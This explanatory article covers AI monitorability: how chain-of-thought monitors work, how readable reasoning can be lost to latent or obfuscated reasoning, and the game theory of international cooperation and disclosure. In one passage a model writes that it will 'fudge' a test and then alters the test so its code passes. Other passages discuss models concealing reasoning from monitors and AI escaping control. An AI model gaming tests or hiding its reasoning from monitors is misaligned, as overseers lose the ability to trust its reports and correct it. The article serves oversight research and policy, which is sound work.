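# International collective action on AI monitorability and transparency

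## What makes an AI system monitorable, and who gets to see

The monitorability of an AI system is the degree to which an observer can tell what the system is doing, and whether it is misbehaving, from its actions, outputs, written reasoning and other evidence. A system with low monitorability may still behave well, but nobody can be sure that it does. Keeping a system monitorable can require its developer to spend money or give up speed or capability, and the leading developers compete across national borders. International collective action on monitorability is the attempt by states, or by companies in different states, to accept these tradeoffs together so that none of them falls behind by doing so alone.

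The problem has become pressing because companies now deploy AI models as agents, which browse the internet, use tools, and write and run code over long tasks with little supervision. *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to the subject from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies as the things a monitor should detect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), by researchers at the institute, more simply calls an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. Catching such behaviour matters because developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended.

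### How a monitor works

The monitor is usually another AI model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews the actions and written reasoning of another, the agent. When the agent receives a task, it first writes out its reasoning. Researchers call the text a model writes while working through a problem, before or between its actions and answers, the chain of thought. The agent then acts, for instance by editing a file. The monitor reads the chain of thought together with the action and flags the case if either looks suspicious. The surrounding software can then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case for closer review.

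A model's chain of thought can reveal cheating that is hard to recognize from its actions alone. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a software task that required code good enough to pass a test. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it intended to "fudge" the test, then left the code unchanged and altered the test so that the code would pass. A monitor with access only to the actions would have seen an edited test file and a passing result, which could have been routine maintenance, since honest programmers often edit tests.

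UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, describes four kinds of evidence for overseeing an AI system: its text, its actions, messages between agents, and the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it runs. Activations are in principle the most complete record of the four, but researchers cannot yet read them reliably enough to oversee an agent using activations alone.

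OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or relied on a particular hint. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since a more capable monitor can get more out of the same text. OpenAI built 13 evaluations to measure it. In one type, the researchers change something in the agent's surroundings and check whether the monitor can use the agent's chain of thought to identify why its behaviour changed. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. However, monitorability was very low on one task about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

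### Why models write their reasoning down

Language models came to do much of their thinking in English as a side effect of efforts to improve their performance, not for the sake of oversight. By 2022 researchers had found that models solved harder problems when a prompt told them to think step by step. Developers then began to train models specifically to reason at length before answering, again to improve performance. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates the first convincing results at OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, to a research project in mid-2023. He recalls realizing then, with a colleague, that machines meaningfully smarter than people were coming in their lifetime.

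In July 2025, the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argued for exploiting this side effect. Its authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with one another. The paper called chain-of-thought monitoring a new and fragile opportunity, and asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

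Their argument starts from the Transformer, the design that underlies nearly all frontier models. A Transformer handles text in small units called tokens, and it produces each one by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result reached in an upper layer can return to the lower layers only through the tokens the model writes, which become part of the input to the next pass. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, much as paper does for a person multiplying two long numbers, and any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to go through it.

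Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to write out reasoning even on easy tasks that don't require it. Monitoring that relies on the propensity can still catch misbehaviour, but the propensity could fade or a model could override it. Monitoring that relies on necessity is more reliable, provided that the worst harms, such as sabotage that requires planning and avoiding detection, are hard enough to need written reasoning. They think this is likely for many severe risks but leave open whether it holds in general.

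Models write out their reasoning because they need to, but people can understand it for two other reasons, either of which could change. First, models initially learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so they tend to use words as people do. Second, the reinforcement learning that later turns them into reasoning models typically rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it, which puts less pressure on models to disguise their reasoning. The text is still an incomplete record, because a model can write harmless-looking reasoning while some of the reasoning that matters happens outside the text.

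### How monitorability can be lost

The most complete loss of monitorability would come from latent reasoning, which a model does in its internal numbers instead of in text. When it replaces text altogether, people often call it "neuralese". An ordinary model passes a single token from one step to the next. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a companion post to the paper by Delaney and colleagues, describes a neuralese design in which the model passes its full set of internal numbers back to its first layer. This carries far more information between steps, but in a form that people can't read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) surveys a growing body of research on such designs, which give up a readable chain of thought in return for efficiency. It also cites work by Ramjee (2026), who detected misaligned reasoning in a small class of latent models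 by examining their internal states, so the loss need not be total. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether latent designs will become dominant.

A model's written reasoning can also become unreadable. If developers reward only the final answer, at a large enough scale, training gives the model no reason to keep to ordinary English. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* cites passages from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that contain strings of words with no evident meaning. The same post notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek went to considerable trouble to keep the reasoning of its R1 model readable, which suggests that developers can resist this drift if they want to.

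Training can also make a model's reasoning read well but reveal less. If a developer rewards reasoning that is short, polite or free of alarming statements, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Training the answer to please people can also affect the reasoning, since the same internal machinery often produces both. OpenAI says that it aims to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought for this reason. An absolute ban would have a drawback, however. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that training the steps of a model's reasoning might make the model safer, and that future research could show this to be worth some loss of monitorability.

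Finally, models may need less text as they improve, even without an exotic architecture or a decision to hide anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models can do more without written reasoning when the base model, before any reasoning training, is better at predicting text. Some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make models better at controlling what their chain of thought contains. The paper calls its measures imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their text as they grow more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between better base models and unwritten reasoning.

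Astra, the model OpenAI released in 2026, turned this into a public dispute. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), the company denies that Astra's thinking has moved into a hidden layer. It accepts that the model writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors did, but says this was not intentional. If that is right, the change is harder for policy to address than a deliberate switch to neuralese, because a side effect of making models better is much harder to forbid than a specific design.

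### The monitorability tax

The monitorability tax is the extra cost, or the loss of speed or capability, that a developer accepts to keep a system monitorable. The term has two senses, and the size of the tax may differ greatly between them.

Developers can already make a system easier to monitor by using more computing power each time it runs. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor because it writes out more of its reasoning. If the developer instead used the extra computing power to let the larger model reason for longer, the results would be slightly better but the system would be less monitorable. OpenAI's comparison leaves out the time users spend waiting for an answer, which would also matter to some customers.

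The other sense concerns a cost that does not yet exist. If someone develops a latent architecture that does the same work more cheaply, every developer that stays with text will forgo the saving. Delaney and colleagues mainly have this sense in mind when they describe a coordination problem in which everyone might be better off if all developers kept to monitorable designs, but each may abandon them for fear that a competitor will do so first. They compare the cost to the developer with the safety benefit to society. A company that pays the tax receives only a small part of that benefit.

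A developer can measure the running cost of monitorability on its own machines and decide for each model whether to accept it. The saving it forgoes by keeping models readable depends on what rivals discover, and *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* argues that nobody can know the size of that saving unless unreadable models overtake readable ones. Governments that want to decide in advance must rely on guesses, which so far vary enormously. Even proof that the monitorability tax is low today would be little evidence that it will stay low.

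### Three audiences

Monitoring an AI system requires both readable evidence and access to it. The developer, its own government and other states have very different levels of access, so a system can be fully monitorable to its developer but closed to everyone else.

The developer can record the whole chain of thought, inspect the activations and consult the people who designed the system. OpenAI already monitors the reasoning of its frontier models and of the agents it uses internally. People outside the company generally see less. For a 2025 comparison with its own models, OpenAI chose three others that gave access to their full reasoning. Two of them, DeepSeek's and Kimi K2 Thinking, were built on the work of Chinese developers, so this kind of openness does not depend simply on nationality. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that researchers had little insight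 into whether the Astra model might be hiding something.

Transparency, meaning disclosure to people outside the company, differs from monitorability, and the two can conflict. If a chain of thought has drifted into nonsense, outsiders would learn nothing from it even if the developer published it in full. Korbak and colleagues warn that showing the reasoning to users could tempt a company worried about embarrassment or lawsuits to train that reasoning to look safe. They don't recommend for or against showing it. One alternative is to disclose measurements and let selected outsiders examine the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes giving third parties access and publishing four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the text helps them. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google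 DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four.

A developer's own government can see more than the public, since it can pass laws and demand documents that competitors never see. The clearest example is the European Union, where companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI submit a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the safety measures that signatories can adopt. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the code turns the voluntary reporting that Pachocki and his co-authors requested in 2025 into a filing with a named recipient. Because OpenAI is an American company, the example also shows that the government need not be the developer's own, as long as it has some hold over the developer,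 such as control of a large market.

Other states usually cannot order a foreign laboratory to hand over its logs, and the laboratory's own government may prefer that they learn nothing. Yet a state that accepts limits on its developers in return for limits abroad needs some way to tell whether the other side is complying. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published at Oxford, notes that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on this. Evidence that is good enough when a company cooperates may be of little use for checking another state's compliance. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI systems while they are in use, including chain-of-thought monitoring. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already runs commercially, but Ansari rated none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the system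 itself and wants to cheat.

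## Why a state may want monitorable AI and still not require it

The most direct way for a government to keep AI systems monitorable is to require it of its own developers by law. Such a law makes both that country and every other country safer, but the country that imposes it bears nearly all of the burden. Much of the disagreement about international action is over the size of these benefits and the burden.

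### Benefits at home and abroad

Of the benefits of monitorable AI, reliability in government and military use goes most fully to the state itself. If a ministry's AI agent cheats on its task, or an army's agent exceeds its orders, the ministry or the army suffers first. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the American research organisation RAND, argues that risk management should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. On that view, a safety rule is partly an investment in national strength. But a government can get some of this reliability without regulating anyone. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* suggests that it could refuse to buy AI systems that fall below a set level of monitorability. The case for a general requirement therefore rests mainly on the risks that government purchasing does not address.

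Many AI accidents would do most of their damage in the country where they happened, but some would spread to others. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses several such crises. Brundage's chapter describes a "flash war", in which two countries' automated military systems provoke each other faster than their leaders can step in, and the escape of an advanced system from human control. In either case, both a country and its rival gain when that country's systems behave well.

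A monitor may show that a model has begun to deceive its operators before anyone is harmed, and the government that learns of this can share the warning or keep it secret. Kreps, in the same collection, gives a reason to share it. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and may miscalculate. Governments also need warning that monitorability is about to decline. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how much latent reasoning their designs allow.

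A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be shut out of. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the idea to AI. A lower risk of catastrophe fits the definition in the way a stable climate does, and it invites states to free-ride, benefiting from others' safety efforts without contributing. The means of achieving safety fit less well. Skilled people and computing power are scarce, and a state may hesitate to share safety methods that would also help a rival build stronger models. Monitorability is also only partly a public good, because some of its benefits go to a single country, such as protection for its finance ministry, while the reduced chance of a disaster that crosses borders benefits all countries.

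### What the state gives up

The obvious drawback is the monitorability tax. If a state requires monitorable AI, its companies' products will be slower or more expensive, and its own agencies will have weaker tools.

A rule may also drive research abroad. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so national regulation may lead governments to compete for them and do little to make development more responsible. If companies left, the regulating state would lose the industry and also some of the safety benefit, because its rule would no longer cover their research. Moving is probably harder for frontier developers now than in 2019, since their work depends on enormous data centres, but they can still choose where to build new ones.

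Governments worry most about relative power. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing ideas from the leader, which account for about 81% of its progress at the start. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer ideas to absorb as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. These figures come from an assumed scenario, and a monitorability rule would slow a leader without stopping it. But Gan finds that even a slowdown that preserves the lead shortens the time a follower would later need to catch up. A country with a close rival therefore has more to fear from a given slowdown than a country far ahead.

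The value of a lead is uncertain. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that enter a market late can do better than the pioneers because they learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. If that holds for AI, a state that accepts some delay loses less than it fears.

### How the companies' problem returns between governments

Askell and colleagues describe a version of the companies' coordination problem in which one company cuts its spending on safety to develop faster, and its competitors cut theirs to keep up. The companies end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with riskier systems than any of them wanted. Brundage sees the same logic in the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each of which in 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did.

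Other industries have escaped this spiral. Askell and colleagues think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum standard that all of them must meet. A government could do the same for monitorable AI by binding every developer under its jurisdiction, so that none lost ground to a domestic competitor. But the national industry would then be in the same position against foreign rivals as a single careful company is against domestic ones, and no higher authority could bind them all. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) counts the lack of a global enforcer among the main obstacles to coordination on AI.

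A state captures more of the benefit of monitorability than a company does, since it cares about harm to citizens who are neither the company's customers nor its shareholders. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors who gain so much from a public good that they will supply it whether or not others contribute. A great power might be in that position with monitorability even when a single company is not. But a state may also fear losing its lead more than a company does, because the company would lose money while the state may believe that its survival is at stake.

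### A worked illustration

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these amounts interact. Two identical states each decide whether to require monitorability. A state that requires it gains a safety benefit *d* at home, gives the other state a benefit *s*, and incurs a tax *t*. If it acts alone, it also loses an amount *r* of relative position to the other state.

| What happens | Payoff to a state | With d = 4, s = 4, t = 3, r = 3 | With d = 4, s = 4, t = 0.5, r = 0.5 |
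|---|---|---|---|
| Both states require monitorability | d + s − t | 5 | 7.5 |
| Neither does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It acts alone | d − t − r | −2 | 3 |
| Only the other state acts | s + r | 7 | 4.5 |

With the higher costs, a state does better without the rule whatever the other state does. If the other state has no rule, adopting one brings −2 and staying out brings 0. If the other state has a rule, adopting one brings 5 and free-riding brings 7. Both states therefore stay out and get 0, although each would get 5 if both adopted the rule. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With the lower costs, a state does better by adopting the rule in either case. It gets 3 instead of 0 when the other state has no rule, and 7.5 instead of 4.5 when the other has one.

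The general conditions follow from the same comparisons. When the other state has no rule, acting pays if d − t − r is greater than 0. When the other has one, acting pays if d + s − t is greater than s + r. Both reduce to the same condition, that *t* is less than d − r. A joint rule beats having none if d + s − t is greater than 0, or *t* less than d + s. This gives three zones:

- If *t* is below d − r, each state gains by acting alone, and no agreement is needed.
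- If *t* lies between d − r and d + s, neither state will act alone but both would gain from a joint rule, so an agreement can help.
- If *t* is above d + s, even a joint rule costs each state more than it brings.

With *d* and *s* at 4 and *r* at 3, the boundaries fall at 1 and 8. The lost position *r* affects only the lower boundary, because a joint rule leaves the two states' positions unchanged. Stronger rivalry therefore makes acting alone less attractive but doesn't make an agreement less worthwhile. If *r* exceeds *d*, no tax is low enough for a state to act alone.

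The middle zone contains two different obstacles. When *t* is between 1 and 4, the state's own safety benefit exceeds the tax, and only the fear of losing position to a rival stops it from adopting the rule. When *t* is between 4 and 8, the state would not act alone even without a rival, because too much of the benefit goes to other states and its own share is smaller than the tax. In the illustration, anything that reduced the position at stake to below 1 would persuade a state facing a tax of 3 to act alone, without a treaty, but would not change the decision of a state facing a tax of 6.

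The illustration also assumes that one state's rule makes the other safer, which may not hold. Gan tested domestic rules for slowing AI development while a foreign follower kept racing. Two of them, a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before new models could assist research, lowered the chance that the leader's own AI would cause a catastrophe but raised the world's overall chance of one, because the follower could catch up when the systems were at their most dangerous. A monitorability rule that slowed a careful country enough might also raise the overall risk, and *s* would then be negative for a state acting alone.

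### When the obstacle is trust

In the table, each state has one best choice whatever the other does, because the benefits add up separately and a state gets the home benefit *d* even if its rival does nothing. Suppose instead that some safety exists only when both states require monitorability, because one uncontrolled system anywhere could harm them both. Let that shared safety be worth a further 3 to each. With the higher costs, a joint rule now brings 8 and free-riding still brings 7, so a state that expects the other to comply should comply too. Acting alone still brings −2, so a state that expects the other to refuse should refuse. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate only if it is confident that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual refusal are both stable, and the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of confidence that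 the other state will comply.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task, is a "trust dilemma" of this kind. They start from the assumptions of those who favor racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. A state that fell behind would then have reason to attack the leader's project before it finished. The leader would also be building AI powerful enough to defeat great powers, too quickly for methods of control to keep up. Whoever did control that AI could overturn the leader's own political order. A state that took these dangers seriously would prefer no race at all to winning one.

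Katzke and Futerman's numerical example gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* expects 10p from restraint and 1 + p from racing, so restraint is better if *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. In the earlier monitorability example, with payoffs of 8, 7, 0 and −2, cooperation is the better choice only if the other state is more than two thirds likely to comply. Katzke and Futerman conclude that imperfect verification can be enough when mutual restraint is much better than a mutual race. The two calculations support this, and also show how quickly the required confidence rises when the gap is smaller.

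A state's incentive to hold back depends heavily on whether one careless state is enough to endanger everyone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), assumes that it is. In its model, two countries race towards AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, and each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both suffer the same loss *c*. A country that accelerates against a restrained rival raises its chance of finishing first from one half to 1 − *x*, where *x* is the rival's remaining chance. If finishing first is worth *A* and finishing second is worth *B*, the expected gain from accelerating, before subtracting *c*, is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). When this gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable.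 Abraham, Kavner and Moon acknowledge that the game would change if the danger grew with the number of countries accelerating, as it does in the table above.

In several other models, a large enough shared danger also turns a race into a situation where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, though the threshold differs. In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough if catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas yield an assurance game when catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. Below that range the states race, and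 above it each would pause on its own. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar sequence for two companies that adjust their speed continuously. Low risk leads only to racing, intermediate risk allows either racing or restraint, and high risk leads to restraint. They think the result might also apply to the United States and China.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* takes the opposing view that acceleration is the only stable outcome under certain conditions, which it considers AI to meet. It adds that leaders may act to avoid falling behind if they see that as a certain and immediate disaster, and catastrophe as a distant possibility. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that a better understanding of the risks would change this. In their example, a state's payoff is 3 if it races alone and 5 under mutual restraint, because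 racing is dangerous even for the winner. The two sides disagree less about logic than about what leaders believe, which can't be settled with a payoff table.

The argument about superintelligence does not apply directly to monitorability. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors could learn too much about both. They are hopeful about superintelligence because such a project would be separate from the rest of the economy, but a monitorability rule would cover general-purpose models in everyday use. A country that allows unreadable models is also not necessarily racing for dominance. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to study AI safety risks, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Requiring monitorability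 has features of both, because it is a safe practice that may reduce capability. The additive model in the table seems more accurate for ordinary business agents, whose failures mostly hurt their users, while the assurance game better fits the few systems whose failure could endanger other countries.

A prisoner's dilemma can also resemble an assurance game if the states face the same choice repeatedly. In the higher-cost example, a state that abandons a joint rule gains 2 in the first year. If the other state then drops its rule for good, the state that cheated loses 5 in every later year. Cheating is worthwhile only if the state values next year's payoff at less than about 29% of this year's. New generations of models arrive often, so states do face repeated choices about monitorability. Abraham and colleagues warn, however, that the arrival of general AI could end this repetition, and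 that cooperation is harder to sustain when states expect it soon. The threat to drop the rule in response also works only if cheating is detected, and an agreement's design must address how likely detection needs to be. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to maintain when companies can hide their internal capabilities for a time, because a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

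Askell and colleagues identify five things that encourage cooperation, each of which a government could try to bring about. They are more trust that the other side will cooperate, larger gains from mutual cooperation, smaller losses from cooperating alone, smaller gains from exploiting a cooperative partner, and greater harm from mutual refusal. Their definition of a collective action problem requires only that each party expects to do better by refusing, given what it thinks others will do. It therefore covers both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, which need different remedies. Reassurance alone can solve an assurance game, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma a state that fully trusts its rival will still cheat, so the payoffs have to change.

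### Where two identical states mislead

The higher-cost example can be extended to three states, with each state's rule giving 4 to every other country. If two states adopt the rule and the third stays out, each adopter gets 4 + 4 − 3 − 3 = 2, so a partial agreement can be worth having. But the outsider does far better, because it gets 8 from the others' safety plus the position they lose, and this tempts each adopter to drop the rule. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to shrink the range of conditions in which a pause is rational. They defend a two-state model for now by arguing that the necessary computing power and talent are highly concentrated. That defence is weaker for monitorability if developers can move to a third country that has no rule.

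**Governments that disagree about the risk.** Suppose one state accepts the higher-cost numbers while the other values its own safety benefit and the spillover at only 1 each. A joint rule brings the first state 5 and the second 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the second refuses. If the first state made a concession worth 2, perhaps on trade, they would end up with 3 and 1. Askell and colleagues note that this kind of bargaining can make cooperation possible when the total gain is positive but one party would lose. It fails if neither side will make a concession, or if a state exaggerates its indifference to get a larger one. Differences in strength are a separate problem. Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which the leading state would choose to pause but the trailing state would race, because the trailing state sees a chance to overtake and doesn't fear catastrophe enough to hold back.

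Within a state, developers bear the tax directly and know it, while the safety benefit is spread thinly over the whole population. If lobbying leads a government to give the tax on its developers three times its proper weight, a tax of 3 counts as 9, above the upper boundary of 8, and the government will reject even a joint rule that would benefit the country. Roussel and colleagues make the related point that elections can lead a governing party to favour short-term choices over the long-term national interest. Developers may also lobby for regulation. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's request for rules on facial recognition, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect established companies. A joint rule is also a partial test of what developers want, because a company whose only objection is foreign competition should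 drop it once its rivals accept the same rule.

**States that care about relative gains.** Apart from the position a state loses by acting alone, the payoffs so far include only what it gets for itself. A state may also count its rival's gains as its own loss. Let *w* be the weight it gives them, from 0 for indifference to 1 for a state that cares only about the difference. Adopting the rule changes a state's own payoff by d − t − r and raises its rival's by s + r, so the state will adopt only if d − t − r is greater than w(s + r). In the low-cost example, 3 must exceed 4.5w, so a state with *w* above two thirds will refuse the rule even though adopting it would raise its own payoff. Cooperation is somewhat more stable in trust dilemmas with very large shared stakes. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint stays stable until *w* reaches 0.8. Askell and colleagues treat an unwarranted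 focus on relative gains as a misconception to correct, which it often is between companies. But a rival's gain can be a real threat between states that might go to war, so a government may be right to give it heavy weight.

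## The case that countries and companies can act without a treaty

Many proposals for keeping AI systems monitorable call for action only by companies or a single government, so they could take effect without a treaty. Their supporters can accept that states are tempted to free-ride and that a state acting alone may lose some of its lead. They need only believe either that the tax is low enough (below *d* − *r* in the illustration above) for a careful state to gain by acting alone, or that some steps with a lower tax are worth taking whatever rivals do.

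Few companies would have to act. The European Commission says the safety chapter of its code of practice is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. In a group this small, each company can follow what the others publish, and a practice that one company starts can spread quickly.

These companies also say that they value monitorability. The position paper by Korbak and colleagues had authors at four of them, including Pachocki. Constantin reports that Pachocki has since warned against a race into unmonitorability. On safety more broadly, some companies have acted without a treaty requiring it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents misbehaved. But the slowdowns followed public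 embarrassment, whereas monitorability could decline for a long time before anything went visibly wrong.

Disclosure is the easiest step because a developer can publish a measurement of its model's monitorability without changing the model. Developers already publish a system card, a document describing the model's tests and risks, with each major release. In the illustration, *t* and *r* are both close to zero for disclosure, so even a small domestic benefit would justify requiring it.

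### Norms that developers set for themselves

The industry set out its own view of good practice in the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief. The Forum wants developers to devise standard tests of monitorability, report the results where appropriate, and consider the scores when choosing algorithms, data and architecture. It asks them not to train the chain of thought to "look nice", and for the same reason it declines to recommend publishing the text. It prefers architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until researchers can learn as much by inspecting a model's internals.

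The Forum qualifies both its preference about architecture and its advice about training with "all else equal", and adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. All else is rarely equal when companies are competing. The brief's example of restraint is forgoing an algorithmic change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible, which a company could do without losing much. A change that made the model far more capable and its reasoning somewhat harder to follow would be a real test of the norm, and the Forum gives no guidance on it.

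Redwood Research proposes a way to make such choices easier for outsiders to judge. It wants each company to publish a policy in advance, explaining which designs it thinks could degrade monitorability, what test results would show that a particular design does not degrade it, and how the company will trade performance against monitorability. About every six months, outside experts would review the company's evidence, run their own experiments and report to the public. The reviews would also cover unreleased models that were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood wants to include prototypes because a company can abandon a design more cheaply early in its development.

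Companies guard their architectures closely, so Redwood suggests that reviewers need not see them. It might be enough to interview employees and give them a way to tell the reviewers if the company's account was false. This would work best where employees can speak freely and the law protects them when they do.

### Five things to disclose

The most detailed plan for disclosure is *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They break chain-of-thought monitoring into five conditions, and if an early one fails, the later ones no longer matter. The model must reason in text and need to do so for complex tasks; the text must be in readable language; it must reflect the model's actual reasoning; the monitor must catch harmful behaviour; and reading the text must help the monitor more than watching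 actions alone.

To decide what companies should report, Davies and Bearman collected 21 candidate measures from research papers and company documents. They scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria: how informative it is, whether there is a validated way to measure it, whether an outsider could verify the result, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely developers are to publish it. They chose at least one measure for each condition, compared these measures with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026, and gave all three companies the same marks.

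| Condition | What the developer would disclose | Score out of 25 | Current disclosure by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reasons in text and needs to | The raw chain of thought and basic details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders | 22 for the text, 17 for the architecture | Partial |
| The text is readable | A legibility rating from 0 to 4 | 18 | Partial |
| The text reflects the actual reasoning | Results from three kinds of faithfulness test | 19 to 20 | Partial |
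| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | 19 | Partial |
| Reading the text helps | How much better a monitor does with the text than with actions alone | 16 | Full |

No single test detects every way a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing but produce text unrelated to that computation. Or its choice of words may carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see.

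Outside access scored highest, partly because outsiders can't check the other measurements without the text. Developers have reasons to refuse it, since competitors could train their own models on the text and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore limit access to qualified parties such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Several developers have already shared the raw reasoning of their internal models for a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

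The scoring also shows what disclosure is likely to miss. Davies and Bearman call training pressure on the chain of thought the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning, and give it the highest score for informativeness. Its total is still only 12, because outsiders cannot verify it and companies treat the details of their training as commercial secrets. The measures they chose mostly detect a loss of monitorability and reveal much less about its causes. The scores are rough, because one researcher assigned them and a co-author reviewed them, with comments from about ten others, and the scale defines only its lowest and highest values.

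In the audit, "partial" may mean that a company tested only one kind of task, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or released only summaries. The one full row is the best evidence that a norm can spread without a law. In March 2026 OpenAI became the first developer to report, as part of a standard release, how much the chain of thought helps a monitor. By mid-October Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reporting it too. But the companies use different tasks and measures, so nobody can yet rank their models by monitorability.

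That weakness is partly deliberate. Davies and Bearman specify what information to report and let developers choose the tests, so that companies can use the best current method and have no single score to game. As a result, a company can't easily tell whether its rival is keeping up the same standard, even though that assurance is one of the main reasons Davies and Bearman give for disclosure. A rule meant to build confidence between competitors would need to require at least some common tests.

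### What existing laws and pledges require

Existing rules touch on monitorability but do not require it. The most direct wording is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Before releasing a model, a signatory must decide whether the model's systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) are acceptable. If they are not, it must adopt appropriate safety measures, which according to ALLAI can include "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning", cleaning the training data or releasing the model in stages. A developer may therefore choose a measure other than transparency, and need not choose transparency at all if it finds the risks acceptable. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, five days before the position paper by Korbak and colleagues appeared, which may help to explain why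 the code includes readable reasoning only as an example.

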